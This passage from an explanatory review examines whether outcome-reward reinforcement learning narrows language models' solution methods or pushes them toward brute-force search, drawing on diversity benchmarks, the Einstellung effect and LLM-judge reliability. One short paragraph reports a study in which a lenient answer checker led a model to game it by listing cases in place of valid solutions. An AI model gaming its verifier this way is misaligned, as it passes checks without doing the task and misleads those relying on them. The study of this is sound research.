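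It also depends on habits carrying over from one problem to another. The examples above follow a single problem through many updates, but DeepSeek says it went through R1-Zero's training problems only 1.6 times, which leaves little time for a lead to build up on any one of them. If outcome rewards taught the model to search, they probably did so by reinforcing a general habit across thousands of different problems. Training would encourage that habit if the set were full of 24 games and discourage it if the set were full of problems with too many cases to check.

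## What do experiments show about training and the range of methods a model uses?

Outcome rewards can teach a model habits that carry over to new problems. In several experiments, small models trained this way got more answers right but produced a narrower range of solutions, even on problems they hadn't trained on. We would expect this if methods that are more common early in training become even more common as it continues. But the narrower range doesn't show that the remaining solutions use brute force, and the few studies that compare search before and after training, or with and without it, have mixed results.

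### A debate about repeated attempts

The debate began with *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025), by Yue, Chen and colleagues. They compared models before and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) using pass@k (success in at least one of k attempts). According to *The Choice of Divergence* (2025), by Li, Zhou and colleagues, they found that training improved accuracy on a single attempt, but given many attempts, the trained models often did no better than the originals, or did worse. In Li, Zhou and colleagues' own experiments, trained models could solve only about 85% of the problems they could solve before training.

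A loss of variety would explain this. A model that solves a problem in 5% of its attempts has a 96% chance of solving it at least once in 64 attempts. But if training leads it to take the same wrong approach every time, more attempts won't help.

The main reply is that reinforcement learning can also expand what a model can solve. *ProRL* (2025) argues that prolonged training does this. In *SimpleRL-Zoo*, Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2025) report that Mistral-Small-24B, after training with outcome rewards, beat the original model by 13 to 30 percentage points on two sets of competition problems, for every k they tried up to 128.

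The starting model seems to matter. Zhou and Li tested two Qwen models that Zeng and colleagues had trained with much the same recipe. Across six mathematics benchmarks, the 7B model's pass@1 rose from 0.379 to 0.510, but its pass@64 barely changed, from 0.754 to 0.760. The 14B model's pass@64 stayed at 0.774. Before this training, the larger Qwen models already checked their work and broke problems into parts, while Mistral almost never checked or backtracked, so Mistral may have had more to gain from it.

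Pass@k is also only an indirect measure of variety, so counting distinct solutions is more informative. A model can succeed repeatedly with one method, or reach a right answer by chance. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would produce the right one at least once in 128 attempts about 12% of the time.

### Counting distinct solutions

d'Aliberti and colleagues built a benchmark called ModeBench for this purpose. It has five kinds of problem, each with several correct solutions. A program checks each answer and identifies its solution mode, so the results don't depend on an LLM judge.

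| Domain | Task | What makes a solution different |
|---|---|---|
| Graph colouring | Colour the points of a network so that no two linked points match | A different colouring |
| Countdown | Combine the given numbers to reach a target | A different calculation, ignoring the order of terms in sums and products |
| Python factors | Write a one-line function that returns a factor of each of four numbers | A different list of factors |
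| MathIR | Solve an equation by choosing operations from a menu | A different series of intermediate equations |
| PantryPlan | Choose ingredients that satisfy dietary and other limits | A different set of ingredients |

Modes can be different ways of reaching the same answer only in Countdown and MathIR. In Countdown, for example, 3, 6 and 9 can make 18 as 3 + 6 + 9 or as 6 × 9 ÷ 3. In the other domains, different modes are different answers or functions with different outputs.

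To measure diversity, d'Aliberti and colleagues take the share q of a model's correct attempts that fall in each mode, and calculate

diversity = 1 − Σq².

The score is the chance that two correct attempts, picked at random, use different modes. One of the graph problems has six points, three of them already coloured, and four valid ways to colour the rest, each of which counts as a mode. A model that gives each colouring equally often scores 1 − 4 × 0.25² = 0.75. If it gives one colouring 90% of the time and another 10%, it scores 1 − (0.81 + 0.01) = 0.18. Wrong attempts don't count, so a model can't raise its score just by being right more often.

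The experiments used three algorithms to train Qwen2.5-3B on each domain: GRPO, Dr. GRPO and the newer MaxRL. Each training set had 384 problems, and the model went through them eight times, making 16 attempts at a problem for each update. The test set had 128 other problems. Averaged over five training runs, diversity fell in 14 of the 15 combinations of domain and algorithm. The biggest change was in the Python domain, where the model solved 73 of the 128 test problems in more than one way before training, and as few as 22 after training with Dr. GRPO.

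The averages before and after training don't always cover the same problems. The diversity score needs at least two correct attempts at a problem, and a trained model achieves that on more problems, so some of the change in the averages could come from the difference in problems. This can't explain the Python result, which is a count over all 128 problems.

The model also made eight passes through the training problems, compared with the 1.6 that DeepSeek reports for R1-Zero, so solutions it favoured early had more time to pull further ahead. But the test problems were new, so the narrower range of solutions can't just come from memorising one answer to each training problem. The model had learned a more general preference for some solutions over others.

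### Frontier models are narrow too

d'Aliberti and colleagues also gave the benchmark to seven leading models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It made eight attempts at each of 128 harder graph problems and got all 1,024 right, but each set of eight attempts contained an average of only 1.16 different colourings. Two attempts at the same problem matched 95.1% of the time, which is a diversity score of about 0.05.

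Sampling more did little to widen the range of solutions. The Python problems have several hundred solutions on average, but 512 attempts at one problem produced only one to four of them.

Across the first three difficulty levels, the seven models answered 99.1% of questions correctly and had an average diversity of 0.232. The most diverse model with fewer than two billion parameters had a diversity of 0.570, but got only 27.3% of its answers right.

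These figures can't be attributed to RLVR, because nobody measured the frontier models before and after it. The models' narrow range of methods could come from their pretraining text, the worked examples used to fine-tune them, or another kind of reinforcement learning. It may also be a side effect of being good at the task. The prompts ask for one answer with no explanation, so a model that reliably finds a valid colouring doesn't need to produce another.

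Different models settled on different answers, so the problem alone doesn't determine which solution a model uses. Turning off extended reasoning made the models less accurate but had no consistent effect on diversity, so long reasoning doesn't seem to be what limits the diversity of their solutions.

### Routes that a model stops starting

When a solution disappears during training, the model may have forgotten how to carry it out, or it may have stopped trying it. Zhou and Li separated these possibilities using Countdown problems with three or four numbers, which are small enough for a program to list every valid solution. They grouped solutions by their first number and operation. To make 24 from 4, 5, 7 and 9, for example, both 4 × 7 − (9 − 5) and 4 × 9 − 7 − 5 begin with "4 ×". The chance of solving a problem by a given route is then

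P(start the route) × P(finish it, once started).

Zhou and Li trained Qwen2.5-3B with PPO and saved copies along the way. Each copy made 320 attempts at each of 150 new problems. Solution coverage is the share of all valid solutions that appeared in those attempts.

| Updates | pass@1 | pass@256 | Solution coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001 | 0.228 | 0.097 |
| 25 | 0.005 | 0.416 | 0.189 |
| 50 | 0.051 | 0.596 | 0.337 |
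| 75 | 0.129 | 0.543 | 0.283 |
| 150 | 0.323 | 0.457 | 0.152 |
| 275 | 0.285 | 0.385 | 0.111 |

Between updates 50 and 275, pass@1 rose from 0.051 to 0.285, while coverage fell by two thirds, from 0.337 to 0.111. (The text of the paper gives the rise in pass@1 as more than fiftyfold, which fits the figure at update 25, but the rise from update 50 is less than sixfold.) In a GRPO run that someone else had made public, pass@1 rose from 0.121 to 0.429 and coverage fell from 0.467 to 0.268.

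Coverage rose before it fell, so the measured change depends on the starting point. Zhou and Li start from update 50 because the untrained model wrote fewer than 3% of its answers in a valid format. The final model has slightly higher coverage than the untrained one and a much higher pass@256. So training first made a range of solutions usable, then removed most of that range.

Coverage roughly halved, from 0.564 to 0.286, even on the 58 problems that the model could solve at both update 50 and update 275, so the fall isn't only due to the model losing the ability to solve harder problems.

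Zhou and Li tested whether the model could still finish the neglected routes by supplying the first step in text such as "Let me try: 4 *". At update 275, the model completed a chosen route in 1.8% of its attempts without this help and 21.2% with it. Some increase was inevitable because a model can't finish a route it doesn't start, so a better comparison is with update 50, when the model completed 11.3% with the same help. Between the two updates, the model became better at finishing these routes but less likely to start them.

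The same was true of 28 routes that the model had used at update 50 but never produced in 320 attempts at update 275. When given the first step, it completed these routes 47.5% of the time at update 50 and 52.9% at update 275. With so few routes, that difference could be chance, but there is no sign that the model had forgotten them.

Zhou and Li took valid solutions from their program and compared how likely the model was to write each token early and late in training. Tokens up to the first operation became about 90 times less likely on average, while later tokens became only about 1.3 times less likely.

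This is similar to the arithmetic results, where models used shortcuts mainly when a prompt encouraged them. Here, though, a general prompt asking for a different valid method raised the trained model's coverage only from 0.111 to 0.125, so the model apparently needed to be given the first step.

The PPO run may have exaggerated the narrowing because it used one attempt per problem in each update and no penalty for drifting from the original model. *Preserving Reasoning Diversity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Adaptive Replay* (Li, Galhotra and Cardie, 2026) reports a toy simulation in which chance alone made one of two equally good methods more common than the other. The gap was generally larger with fewer attempts per update, and only 2.6% of methods that became rare recovered within 200 updates.

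### When the range survives

Zhou and Li also found two exceptions. The first is supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate worked examples. A 3B model trained on solutions from their program reached 0.709 coverage and 0.333 pass@1. The late model from the GRPO run had a higher pass@1, 0.429, but much lower coverage, 0.268. Showing the model more solutions per problem also raised coverage, from 0.471 with one solution to 0.766 with eight.

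The comparison is uneven because the program gave the fine-tuned model a variety of solutions, while the GRPO model had to find its own. Still, it shows that a small model can use many methods and be fairly accurate.

The second exception is more relevant because it includes RLVR. The developers of OLMo-3, an open model, released a copy after each stage of training: first supervised fine-tuning, then direct preference optimization (DPO), which uses pairs of better and worse responses, and finally RLVR. The table compares it with the 7B Qwen model, which went straight from its base version to RLVR. The last column measures how much the first calculation varies between attempts at the same problem (higher means more variety).

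| 7B model | pass@1 | pass@64 | Variety of first calculation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen base | 0.379 | 0.754 | 1.063 |
| Qwen after RLVR | 0.510 | 0.760 | 0.744 |
| OLMo-3 after fine-tuning | 0.447 | 0.781 | 1.189 |
| OLMo-3 after DPO | 0.508 | 0.784 | 1.269 |
| OLMo-3 after RLVR | 0.613 | 0.828 | 1.137 |

RLVR reduced the variety of first calculations by 30% in Qwen and 10% in OLMo-3, and OLMo-3's pass@64 went up. RLVR therefore doesn't always cause a large loss of variety. The two models differ in their original training, their data and the details of their reinforcement learning, so the comparison can't show which of these explains OLMo-3's smaller loss.

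Some narrowing may be useful. *Select and Improve* (2026) describes a controlled experiment with two kinds of arithmetic problem, one suited to working forwards and the other to working backwards. Before reinforcement learning, some models learned only one method from examples and others learned both. Reinforcement learning raised the accuracy of the models that had learned both from about 80% overall to at least 95% on each kind of problem. Models that had learned only one method mastered the problems suited to that method but barely improved on the rest.

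In that experiment, reinforcement learning taught models when to use methods they already had but didn't give them new ones. *Reshaping Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) similarly finds that after RLVR, models relied more on reasoning patterns with high success rates and less on those with low ones. The tasks were Countdown, long arithmetic and difficult mathematics problems.

If training usually works this way, a model that knows both a search and a shortcut should learn to prefer whichever works more often, as the simple model of training predicted.

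### Fewer methods doesn't mean more brute force

A model can come to use a narrower range of methods without becoming more likely to use brute-force search. Zhou and Li give an example from a set of school mathematics problems. Henry wants to bake twice as many cookies as last year. He bakes 15 more than he meant to, drops 5, and has 110 left. How many did he bake last year?

One method is to work backwards from the 110 cookies Henry has left. Adding the 5 he dropped gives 115, subtracting the 15 extra he baked gives the 100 he meant to bake, and halving that gives the 50 he baked last year. Another method is to solve 2x + 15 − 5 = 110, where x is last year's number. Before RLVR, the 7B Qwen model worked backwards in 10 of its 59 correct attempts. Afterwards it worked backwards in none of 64, and 53 used the equation. Training therefore removed a valid and arguably neater method from these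 attempts, but the model mostly used routine algebra instead, which involves no search.

The diversity scores also don't distinguish brute force from a clever method. A brute-force program that tries colourings in a fixed order and stops at the first valid one scores zero for diversity because it always returns the same colouring. A person who solves every problem with the same clever trick scores zero too.

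The solution modes also don't show how a model found its answer. ModeBench prompts models to give only the answer, and its program analyzes only that answer. A model that writes 6 × 9 ÷ 3 could have reached it directly, by using 9 ÷ 3 to triple the 6, or could have tried a dozen combinations first. Zhou and Li's coverage figures also depend on the final expression, so neither study can show whether training changed how much the model relied on search or insight.

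### What the comparison of V3 and R1 can show

In the most direct comparison of brute-force rates, however, Han and colleagues found that R1 used brute force about half as often as V3 (20.0% against 40.8% on the mathematics puzzles), even though R1 had undergone large-scale reinforcement learning to improve its reasoning.

The most serious problem with this comparison is that the judge could see much more of V3's work than of R1's. The judge labelled 20% of R1's mathematics answers as brute force. If about a quarter of the other 80% involved a search that the judge couldn't see, R1's true rate would match V3's. The same is true for the logic puzzles. That is a lot of hidden searching, but it's possible because many of R1's responses contained no working.

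DeepSeek trained V3 and R1 separately from the same base model, with different examples and rewards, so V3 is not an earlier version of R1. The difference in their use of brute force could come from the examples, the outcome rewards, or the other rewards that DeepSeek used to make R1 helpful and safe.

Finally, R1 may use brute force less because it is more capable and can find more of the shortcuts. Training would then have reduced brute force by improving the model's ability, even if outcome rewards also strengthened its preference for search over insight when both are available.

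The comparison is evidence against the claim that reasoning training makes models use brute force more often overall, but it can't isolate the effect of rewarding only correct answers.

### Watching search during training

A better test would follow one model through training and record how often it searches. Zeng and colleagues came close to this. They trained ten base models on school and competition mathematics, rewarding only correct final answers, not format. Throughout training, they used GPT-4o to label the models' responses to Olympiad-level problems for enumeration, verification, backtracking and subgoal setting.

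The results varied by model:

- In DeepSeek-Math-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-Small-24B, the share of responses containing enumeration rose roughly three- to fourfold from a low starting level.
- In the two smallest Qwen models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, it rose noticeably.
- In the 7B and 32B Qwen models, which already showed strong reasoning behaviours before training, it barely changed.
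- In an older 7B Mistral model, it stayed low.

This is the clearest evidence here that a pure outcome reward can make a model list possibilities more often, though it also shows that the reward doesn't always do so.

But more enumeration doesn't necessarily mean that the models shifted from insight to brute force. Verification rose by a similar factor in the same three models, and DeepSeek-Math-7B's responses grew from around 300 tokens to over 1,200, which left room for more of both. A response can also include some enumeration without relying on it, as the human solution to the prime-digits puzzle does.

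The labels also don't show whether the problems had shorter solutions that the models didn't use. These models were weak to begin with. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, solved 13.6% of a standard set of competition problems before training and 23.0% afterwards. For a model at that level, learning to go through the cases carefully may be progress.

A reward can more directly encourage a model to list cases when the program that checks answers is too lenient. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) compared controlled runs that differed only in the checker, and found that the more lenient one led a model to list individual cases instead of finding the rule behind them. This is only an analogue of brute force, because the lists weren't valid solutions.

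*SAGE* (2026) searched correct mathematics solutions for keywords associated with particular reasoning patterns. GRPO made the model state constraints explicitly and break problems into parts much more often. Proof by contradiction was extremely rare before training and stayed that way. This fits the idea that training strengthens what a model already does often and leaves rare techniques rare. However, stating the constraints is useful for both brute-force search and insight, and keywords can't show which one followed.

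Search is easier to observe in chess, because a model's working can consist entirely of moves. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) followed two very small models, with 20 and 50 million parameters, as they learned to solve chess puzzles through reinforcement learning. The researchers turned each trace into a tree of the moves the model had considered. During training, the models proposed better moves for both sides and more often chose the best move they had considered. Their choice of moves to consider improved faster than their ability to search deeply, and they still struggled to find continuations of more than five moves.

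## Could the habit have other causes, or be a sensible choice?

Outcome rewards are only one possible reason a finished model checks every case. The model could be copying methods from its training text, or it could settle on the first familiar method that works and miss a better one. Checking every case could also take less work than looking for a better method, in which case the habit may not need correcting. The evidence for each explanation is thin, and more than one could apply to the same model.

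### Copying the methods in the training text

The habit of brute-force search may come from pretraining, before any reinforcement learning, when a language model learns to predict the next token in a large body of text. Much of the mathematics in that text follows a standard procedure step by step, and programmers often post short scripts that solve a puzzle by trying every possible answer. A model that imitates this text will use the usual method even when a shorter one exists.

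Imitation would explain why brute-force rates vary so much between kinds of puzzle. People usually solve puzzles like 3 4 5 = 90 by trying combinations, and V3 mostly did the same. Textbooks teach the factorisation of the difference of two squares, and Gemini 2.5 Flash used it straight away. Imitation would also explain why the larger Qwen models that Zeng and colleagues trained had many of their reasoning habits before reinforcement learning began.

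But written solutions also tend to be tidy. Braingle's own mathematics solutions use brute force only about a third as often as V3's answers. If V3 learned brute-force search from text, it must have learned it from a different kind of text.

If imitation is the cause, rewording a puzzle to resemble a different kind of text should change the method a model uses. Han and colleagues came close to testing this. They took the 30 hardest mathematics puzzles that could be rewritten and had o3 turn each story into a plain competition-style problem. After the rewording, o3, R1 and one of the smaller models trained to imitate R1 all got slightly more answers right. The researchers reported only accuracy, so the results don't show whether the models also searched less.

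DeepSeek trained the smaller models on R1's output, so if imitation passes on a choice of method, they should use brute force about as often as R1 does. On the mathematics puzzles, R1 used brute force where the human solution didn't in 14.0% of cases, but the three smaller models did so in 24.4% to 27.6%, closer to V3's 31.2%. On the logic puzzles, the figure was 13.7% for R1 and 18.0% to 30.8% for the smaller models.

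So the models trained on R1's text didn't pick up its low rate. This isn't a clean test, because these models are much weaker than R1 and may have copied its style without being able to find its shortcuts. They also learned from R1's reasoning traces, which may contain searches that its visible responses leave out.

Imitation and outcome rewards could work together, since training on outcome rewards can amplify whichever successful method a model already uses most. Testing a base model before any reinforcement learning would help separate their effects. If the base model already searches as much as the finished model on puzzles the base model can solve, outcome rewards can't be the main cause.

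### A familiar method can hide a better one

People also miss short solutions when they know a longer one that works. Psychologists call this the Einstellung effect, after a German word for a mental set. The classic demonstration is a 1942 experiment by the psychologist Abraham Luchins, who asked volunteers to measure out amounts of water using three jars. Bilalić and McLeod (2014), in *Why Good Thoughts Block Better Ones*, give an example with jars that hold 21, 127 and 3 units and a target of 100. The solution is to fill the second jar, pour off enough to fill the first, then fill the third twice:

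127 − 21 − 3 − 3 = 100.

After five problems that could be solved by the same method, Luchins gave the volunteers two that could also be solved by a shorter one. With jars of 23, 49 and 3 and a target of 20, the practised method works (49 − 23 − 3 − 3), but so does 23 − 3. More than 80% of the volunteers missed the shorter method. Only the shorter method worked on the next problem, and 64% of the volunteers failed to solve it. In a control group that had skipped the five practice problems, 5% failed.

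Those volunteers had practised for only a few minutes, so the result may not apply to experts. Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet (2008), in *Inflexibility of experts—Reality or myth?*, tested 34 strong chess players on a position with two forced wins. One was smothered mate, a five-move sequence that most players learn early. The other was less familiar but took only three moves. The researchers asked for the shortest win and set no time limit. Players who missed the three-move win then saw the same position with one bishop moved so that smothered mate no longer worked.

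| Level | Players | Found the three-move win with smothered mate available | Found it without smothered mate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grandmaster | 6 | 100% | Not tested |
| International master | 6 | 50% | 100% |
| Master | 11 | 18% | 100% |
| Candidate master | 11 | 0% | 100% |

A separate group of 24 weaker players saw only the second position. Among the best of them, 63% found the three-move win, so international masters distracted by a familiar solution did about as well as much weaker players who were not distracted. Twelve other experts, shown both solutions, did not expect the distraction to matter this much. They predicted that 74% of masters and 59% of candidate masters would find the shorter solution.

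The timings suggest that some players may have stopped looking too early. Those who missed the shorter win typically spent only eight or nine seconds looking for it after spotting smothered mate. In the second position, masters took an average of 44 seconds to find the same win, and candidate masters took 120.

Eye tracking suggests that attention matters too. Bilalić and McLeod describe an experiment in which five experts looked at the first position for an average of 37 seconds and all concluded that smothered mate was the quickest win. The experts said they were looking for a faster win, but their eyes stayed on the squares involved in smothered mate.

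The effect also depends on the familiar method being good enough. Sheridan and Reingold (2013), in *The Mechanisms and Boundary Conditions of the Einstellung Effect in Chess*, gave 17 experts and 17 novices positions with a tempting familiar move. When that move was good but not the best, 8 players in each group chose it. When it was a blunder, no expert chose it. Brute force on a small puzzle is like the first case, because it gives the right answer and the solver has no reason to look further.

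### Do language models get stuck in the same way?

If fixation causes unnecessary searching in models, ruling out the familiar method should reveal the shorter one, as moving the bishop did. Han and colleagues came closest to testing this when they told models to avoid brute force. The instruction more than halved how often o3 used brute force on the mathematics puzzles without lowering its accuracy, which fits fixation, but it barely changed how often V3 did. Fixation should also make a model more likely to use a long method after solving a few problems with it. Haq and colleagues found no sign of this in their small study of chat models, where worked examples improved accuracy but didn't change the number of steps.

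Jang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Model is Stubborn*, tested a different kind of fixation. They altered classic puzzles to make the answers trivial. In Fibonacci's rabbit puzzle, for example, a pair of rabbits breeds every month and the solver counts the growing population. In the altered version, the first pair is permanently infertile, so the number never changes. In one trace, a reasoning model reinterpreted this as "temporarily infertile" and calculated the usual Fibonacci sequence.

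The set has 80 puzzles of this type, built on ten basic ideas. Each model made 16 attempts at each puzzle. Four of the models can answer with or without extended reasoning, which allows a comparison within the same model:

| Model | Accuracy without extended reasoning | Accuracy with it |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 67.7% | 37.2% |
| Qwen3-235B | 64.5% | 38.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 73.3% | 52.8% |
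| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 65.9% | 65.6% |

Not all reasoning models have this problem. Extended reasoning made both Qwen models and Claude much worse but barely affected Gemini. R1 did only slightly worse than V3 (50.6% against 54.0%), and QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, did better than the ordinary chat model Jang and colleagues paired it with (38.4% against 30.2%).

Jang and colleagues also altered competition problems by adding unusual conditions, and found that long reasoning hurt Qwen3-32B's accuracy on the altered problems but helped on the originals. When they cut off the model's reasoning at 2,000 tokens, its accuracy on altered AIME problems rose from 29.6% to 51.5%, while its accuracy on the original AIME problems fell from 72.8% to 28.7%.

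These results are good evidence that models can fall back on a familiar solution, but weaker evidence that doing so causes brute-force search. The familiar solution to a classic puzzle is often clever. The models also got the altered puzzles wrong, whereas a model that uses brute force on a Braingle puzzle may well get it right. And some of the mistakes may have been reasonable guesses about what the user meant, since an odd condition in a famous puzzle could be a typing error. Jang and colleagues told a model that there were no errors in the questions. This helped on the altered AIME problems but didn't eliminate the mistakes. They say they can't tell which part of training is responsible.

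More recent models can still get stuck on a familiar answer. *MedEinst* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 systems on pairs of medical cases in which a few changed details point to a different disease. Even models that were accurate on the ordinary cases often kept the original diagnosis. GPT-5 ignored the decisive symptoms in more than 35% of its errors. However, fixation on an answer may not carry over to the choice of a method.

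### When looking for an insight pays

Checking every case can also be the better choice. Suppose a puzzle has N cases, and that checking one costs one unit of effort. Looking for an insight costs C units and succeeds with probability p. If it fails, the solver checks all N cases after all. Ignoring the small cost of finishing the solution once the insight is found, the average cost of trying for an insight first is

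C + (1 − p)N.

This is less than N when pN is greater than C, so looking for an insight pays when

N > C / p.

For example, suppose a model uses 20 tokens to check a case and 5,000 to look for an insight, which it finds a quarter of the time. Looking for the insight uses as many tokens as 250 checks, so trying it first saves tokens on average when there are more than 250 / 0.25 = 1,000 cases.

C / p is also the average effort needed if you keep trying until an insight appears and every attempt has the same chance of success. The table uses these made-up effort values to compare the strategies on two Braingle puzzles from earlier.

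| Puzzle | Search at once | Try once for an insight, then search | Keep trying for an insight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three students' subjects (64 cases) | 64 | 298 | 1,000 |
| Break-even point (1,000 cases) | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Sandy and Sue (142,857 cases) | 142,857 | 107,393 | 1,000 |

Searching is clearly better for the three students. For Sandy and Sue, giving up after one failed attempt wastes most of the possible saving.

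In practice, a failed attempt makes it more likely that the shortcut is hard to find or doesn't exist. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a puzzle has a shortcut, and a 50% chance of finding it on each attempt if it does. The first attempt succeeds a quarter of the time. If it fails, the chance that a shortcut exists falls to one third, and the next attempt has only a one in six chance of success, so the break-even point rises from 1,000 cases to 1,500. With 1,200 cases, the best plan is to try for a shortcut once and, if that fails, search.

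The break-even point also depends on the puzzle and the tools. Working out how often the four cogs return to their starting positions takes a routine factorisation. If that takes as much work as 10 checks and succeeds 95% of the time, it saves work on average once there are at least 11 cases, so testing all 160 turns is wasteful. A search that can stop at the first answer needs about half as many checks on average, which doubles the break-even point. And if the model can run code, a 300-token program might check millions of cases, which makes a 5,000-token search for an insight hard to justify on token use alone.

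Hasan, Jain and Samin (2026), in *When Does Longer Reasoning Help?*, measured how much of the work on hard problems lies in finding the idea. They gave models 57 Olympiad-level problems, three times each, with a sketch of the solution in at most 25 words. With the sketch, GPT-5.5 completed a proof within 200,000 tokens in 162 of 171 runs. It could almost always carry out a good idea, so most of its remaining difficulty lay in finding one. Claude Opus 4.8 completed 113 runs within the same limit and 153 when the limit was eight times as high, so for that model carrying out the idea was also a substantial part of the work.

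For GPT-5.5 without a sketch, a simple model in which each further block of 200,000 tokens has the same chance of success predicted the results well. That supports the "keep trying" strategy, at least for this model on these problems. But finding an idea this way can take many tokens. If each block has a one-in-four chance of producing the idea, finding it takes 800,000 tokens on average. At 20 tokens a check, brute-force search uses fewer tokens than that when there are under 40,000 cases.

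### Do models choose as if cost mattered?

If models weigh effort in this way, they should search more when there are fewer cases to check, and R1 does. Han and colleagues sorted some of the logic puzzles into those with few arrangements but complicated clues and those with many arrangements but simple clues. R1 used brute force on 10 of the 30 puzzles in the first group (33%) and 13 of the 94 in the second (14%). V3's rates were much closer, at 16 of 30 (53%) and 42 of 95 (44%). V3 often tried possibilities even when there were far too many to check, which a model weighing effort sensibly would not do.

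The arithmetic tests support the same conclusion as R1's results, because models used more shortcuts as the numbers got longer and ordinary calculation took more work. A hint should also reduce searching, since it makes an insight easier to reach and more likely to work, and hints usually did reduce it.

None of this shows that a model compares how much work each method takes. Outcome rewards favour reliable methods but don't penalise length, and search is more reliable when there are fewer cases. A model that responds only to reliability would therefore behave much like one that responds to the amount of work. One way to tell them apart would be to make each check longer without making it more error-prone. A model that responds to the amount of work should then search less, while one that responds only to reliability should search as much as before.

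### Is brute force a fault?

The main objection to brute force is that the number of cases can outgrow any available amount of computing power. Adding a sixth house to the classic five-house grid puzzle, with a sixth option for each trait, raises the number of arrangements from about 25 billion to about 190 trillion. A solver that checks every arrangement then needs 7,776 times as much computing power, while a person solving by deduction needs only a few more clues and some more time.

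Han and colleagues found that models tended to do worse on logic puzzles with many possible arrangements than on those with few, even though Braingle's users rated the two groups about equally difficult. The puzzles with many arrangements typically had between 3 million and 10¹⁵, depending on the category, while the others had between about 85 and 2,200. The researchers suggest that models either struggle with long chains of deduction or rely on brute force, which works only on the puzzles with few arrangements.

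They didn't test either explanation. R1 used brute force more often where it was practical, which fits the second. But it visibly used brute force on only about one in seven of the larger puzzles. Unless it also searched a great deal in its hidden traces, failed searches probably don't explain most of its mistakes there, and long deductions may be the bigger problem.

A long search can also be hard for people to check or learn from. Hasan and colleagues left geometry out of their tests because models can turn geometry problems into algebra too long for a person to practically audit. A list of a hundred thousand cases has the same drawback, although the algebra isn't brute force in the narrow sense. In the Sandy and Sue problem, a search shows that only one pair of amounts works, while an algebraic solution also explains why and can be reused when the limit is higher than a million.

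On the other hand, if each check is correct, a complete search will find every answer or prove that there are none, even if the model never notices a shortcut. A shortcut can fail without warning, as when the arithmetic models applied shortcuts to unsuitable numbers. Thoroughness matters most when a problem has several answers. *Beware of Reasoning Overconfidence* (2025) found that models using short reasoning stopped early on such problems, found few of the solutions, and were still confident that they had them all. The paper also reports that longer reasoning searched more exhaustively and recovered solutions the shorter reasoning had missed.

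Mathematicians have accepted proofs that rely on this kind of checking. According to the four-colour theorem, four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two neighbouring regions share a colour. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the theorem in 1976 by showing that every map must contain at least one of more than 1,400 configurations, and using a computer to check that none of these could appear in a smallest counterexample. Many mathematicians disliked the proof because nobody could check it by hand. A later team reduced the list to 633 configurations, and in 2005 Georges Gonthier completed a version that a proof-checking program could verify in full.

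A computer could check the proof of the four-color theorem only because Appel and Haken had reduced infinitely many maps to a finite list of cases. The proof therefore supports using brute force after an insight, but not as a substitute for one. Later work made the result more certain but not much easier to understand, so a reliable method can still leave people wanting a better explanation.

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, makes a broader case for computation in the essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). Sutton argues that researchers repeatedly tried to build human knowledge into AI systems, but general methods that could use more computing power overtook those systems. In chess, for example, the program that beat the world champion in 1997 relied on massive search, which disappointed researchers who had hoped to succeed by capturing how people understand the game.

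Sutton's advice is about building AI systems over decades, as computing power becomes much cheaper. A model solving a puzzle today has a fixed amount of computing power, and it would take about thirteen doublings to make up for that one extra house. Sutton names both search and learning as methods that keep improving with more computation, so a model that learned from experience to spot shortcuts would fit his advice just as well as one that checked every case.

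## How should the tendency be measured?

Most of the figures on brute force come from an LLM judge that read finished answers, and its labels for method are the least tested part of the evidence. It would be better to count the candidates a model tries in a readable trace, using puzzles of increasing size that the same shortcut solves. Traces can also omit work, so it helps to combine measures that fail in different ways.

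### Checking the judge

Han and colleagues checked o3's verdicts on correctness on only 20 answers per model, which is a small sample. A judge that gets 14% of answers wrong would still pass a 20-answer check without an error about 5% of the time. Pooling all seven models gives 140 answers, which makes an error rate much above 2% unlikely. The researchers report no such check for the brute-force labels, which are harder to get right because the judge can compare a final answer with the published one but has no reference label for the method.

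The judge read the model's response and then the published solution, and replied with only a 1 for brute force or a 0 for anything else. It gave no reasons, so nobody can check why it chose a label. Seeing the published solution may also have influenced it, since a routine calculation can look like brute force next to a neat trick. In a separate test on 14 puzzles, Han and colleagues showed models a correct human solution and told them that a flawed o3 solution was the right one. More than 60% of the time, the models agreed that the human solution was wrong. This is a different task from labelling a method, but it shows how easily a reference solution can sway a model.

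The step counts are a rough test of whether o3 favoured its own answers. On the hardest mathematics puzzles, o3 counted an average of 2.0 creative steps in its own solutions and 2.1 in the human ones, while R1 counted 3.3 in o3's solutions and 3.9 in the human ones. The smaller gap in o3's counts would be expected if o3 favoured its own answers, but with fewer than 30 solutions in each group, the difference between the two models' gaps could easily be chance.

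A little algebra shows how much labelling errors could matter. Let t be the true share of brute-force answers, s the share of those that the judge catches, and f the share of other answers that it wrongly flags. Then

reported rate = s·t + f·(1 − t), so t = (reported rate − f) / (s − f).

Nobody has measured s or f for this judge. If it caught 61% of brute-force answers, as Ren and colleagues' judges did with solution hacks, the true rates on the mathematics puzzles would depend on false alarms as follows:

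| Share of other answers wrongly flagged | o3 (reported 13%) | V3 (reported 40.8%) |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 19% | 66% |
| 5% | 14% | 64% |
| 10% | 6% | 60% |

V3's estimated rate of brute force is high in every row. o3's varies threefold across the rows, and in the last row most of its flagged answers are false positives. The calculation also assumes that the judge is equally accurate for both models, which is doubtful because V3 shows more of its working.

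Human labels are the obvious remedy, but researchers need to report agreement carefully. Suppose two people each label 13% of answers as brute force, completely at random. They will still agree 77% of the time, because most answers get the other label. A statistic called Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

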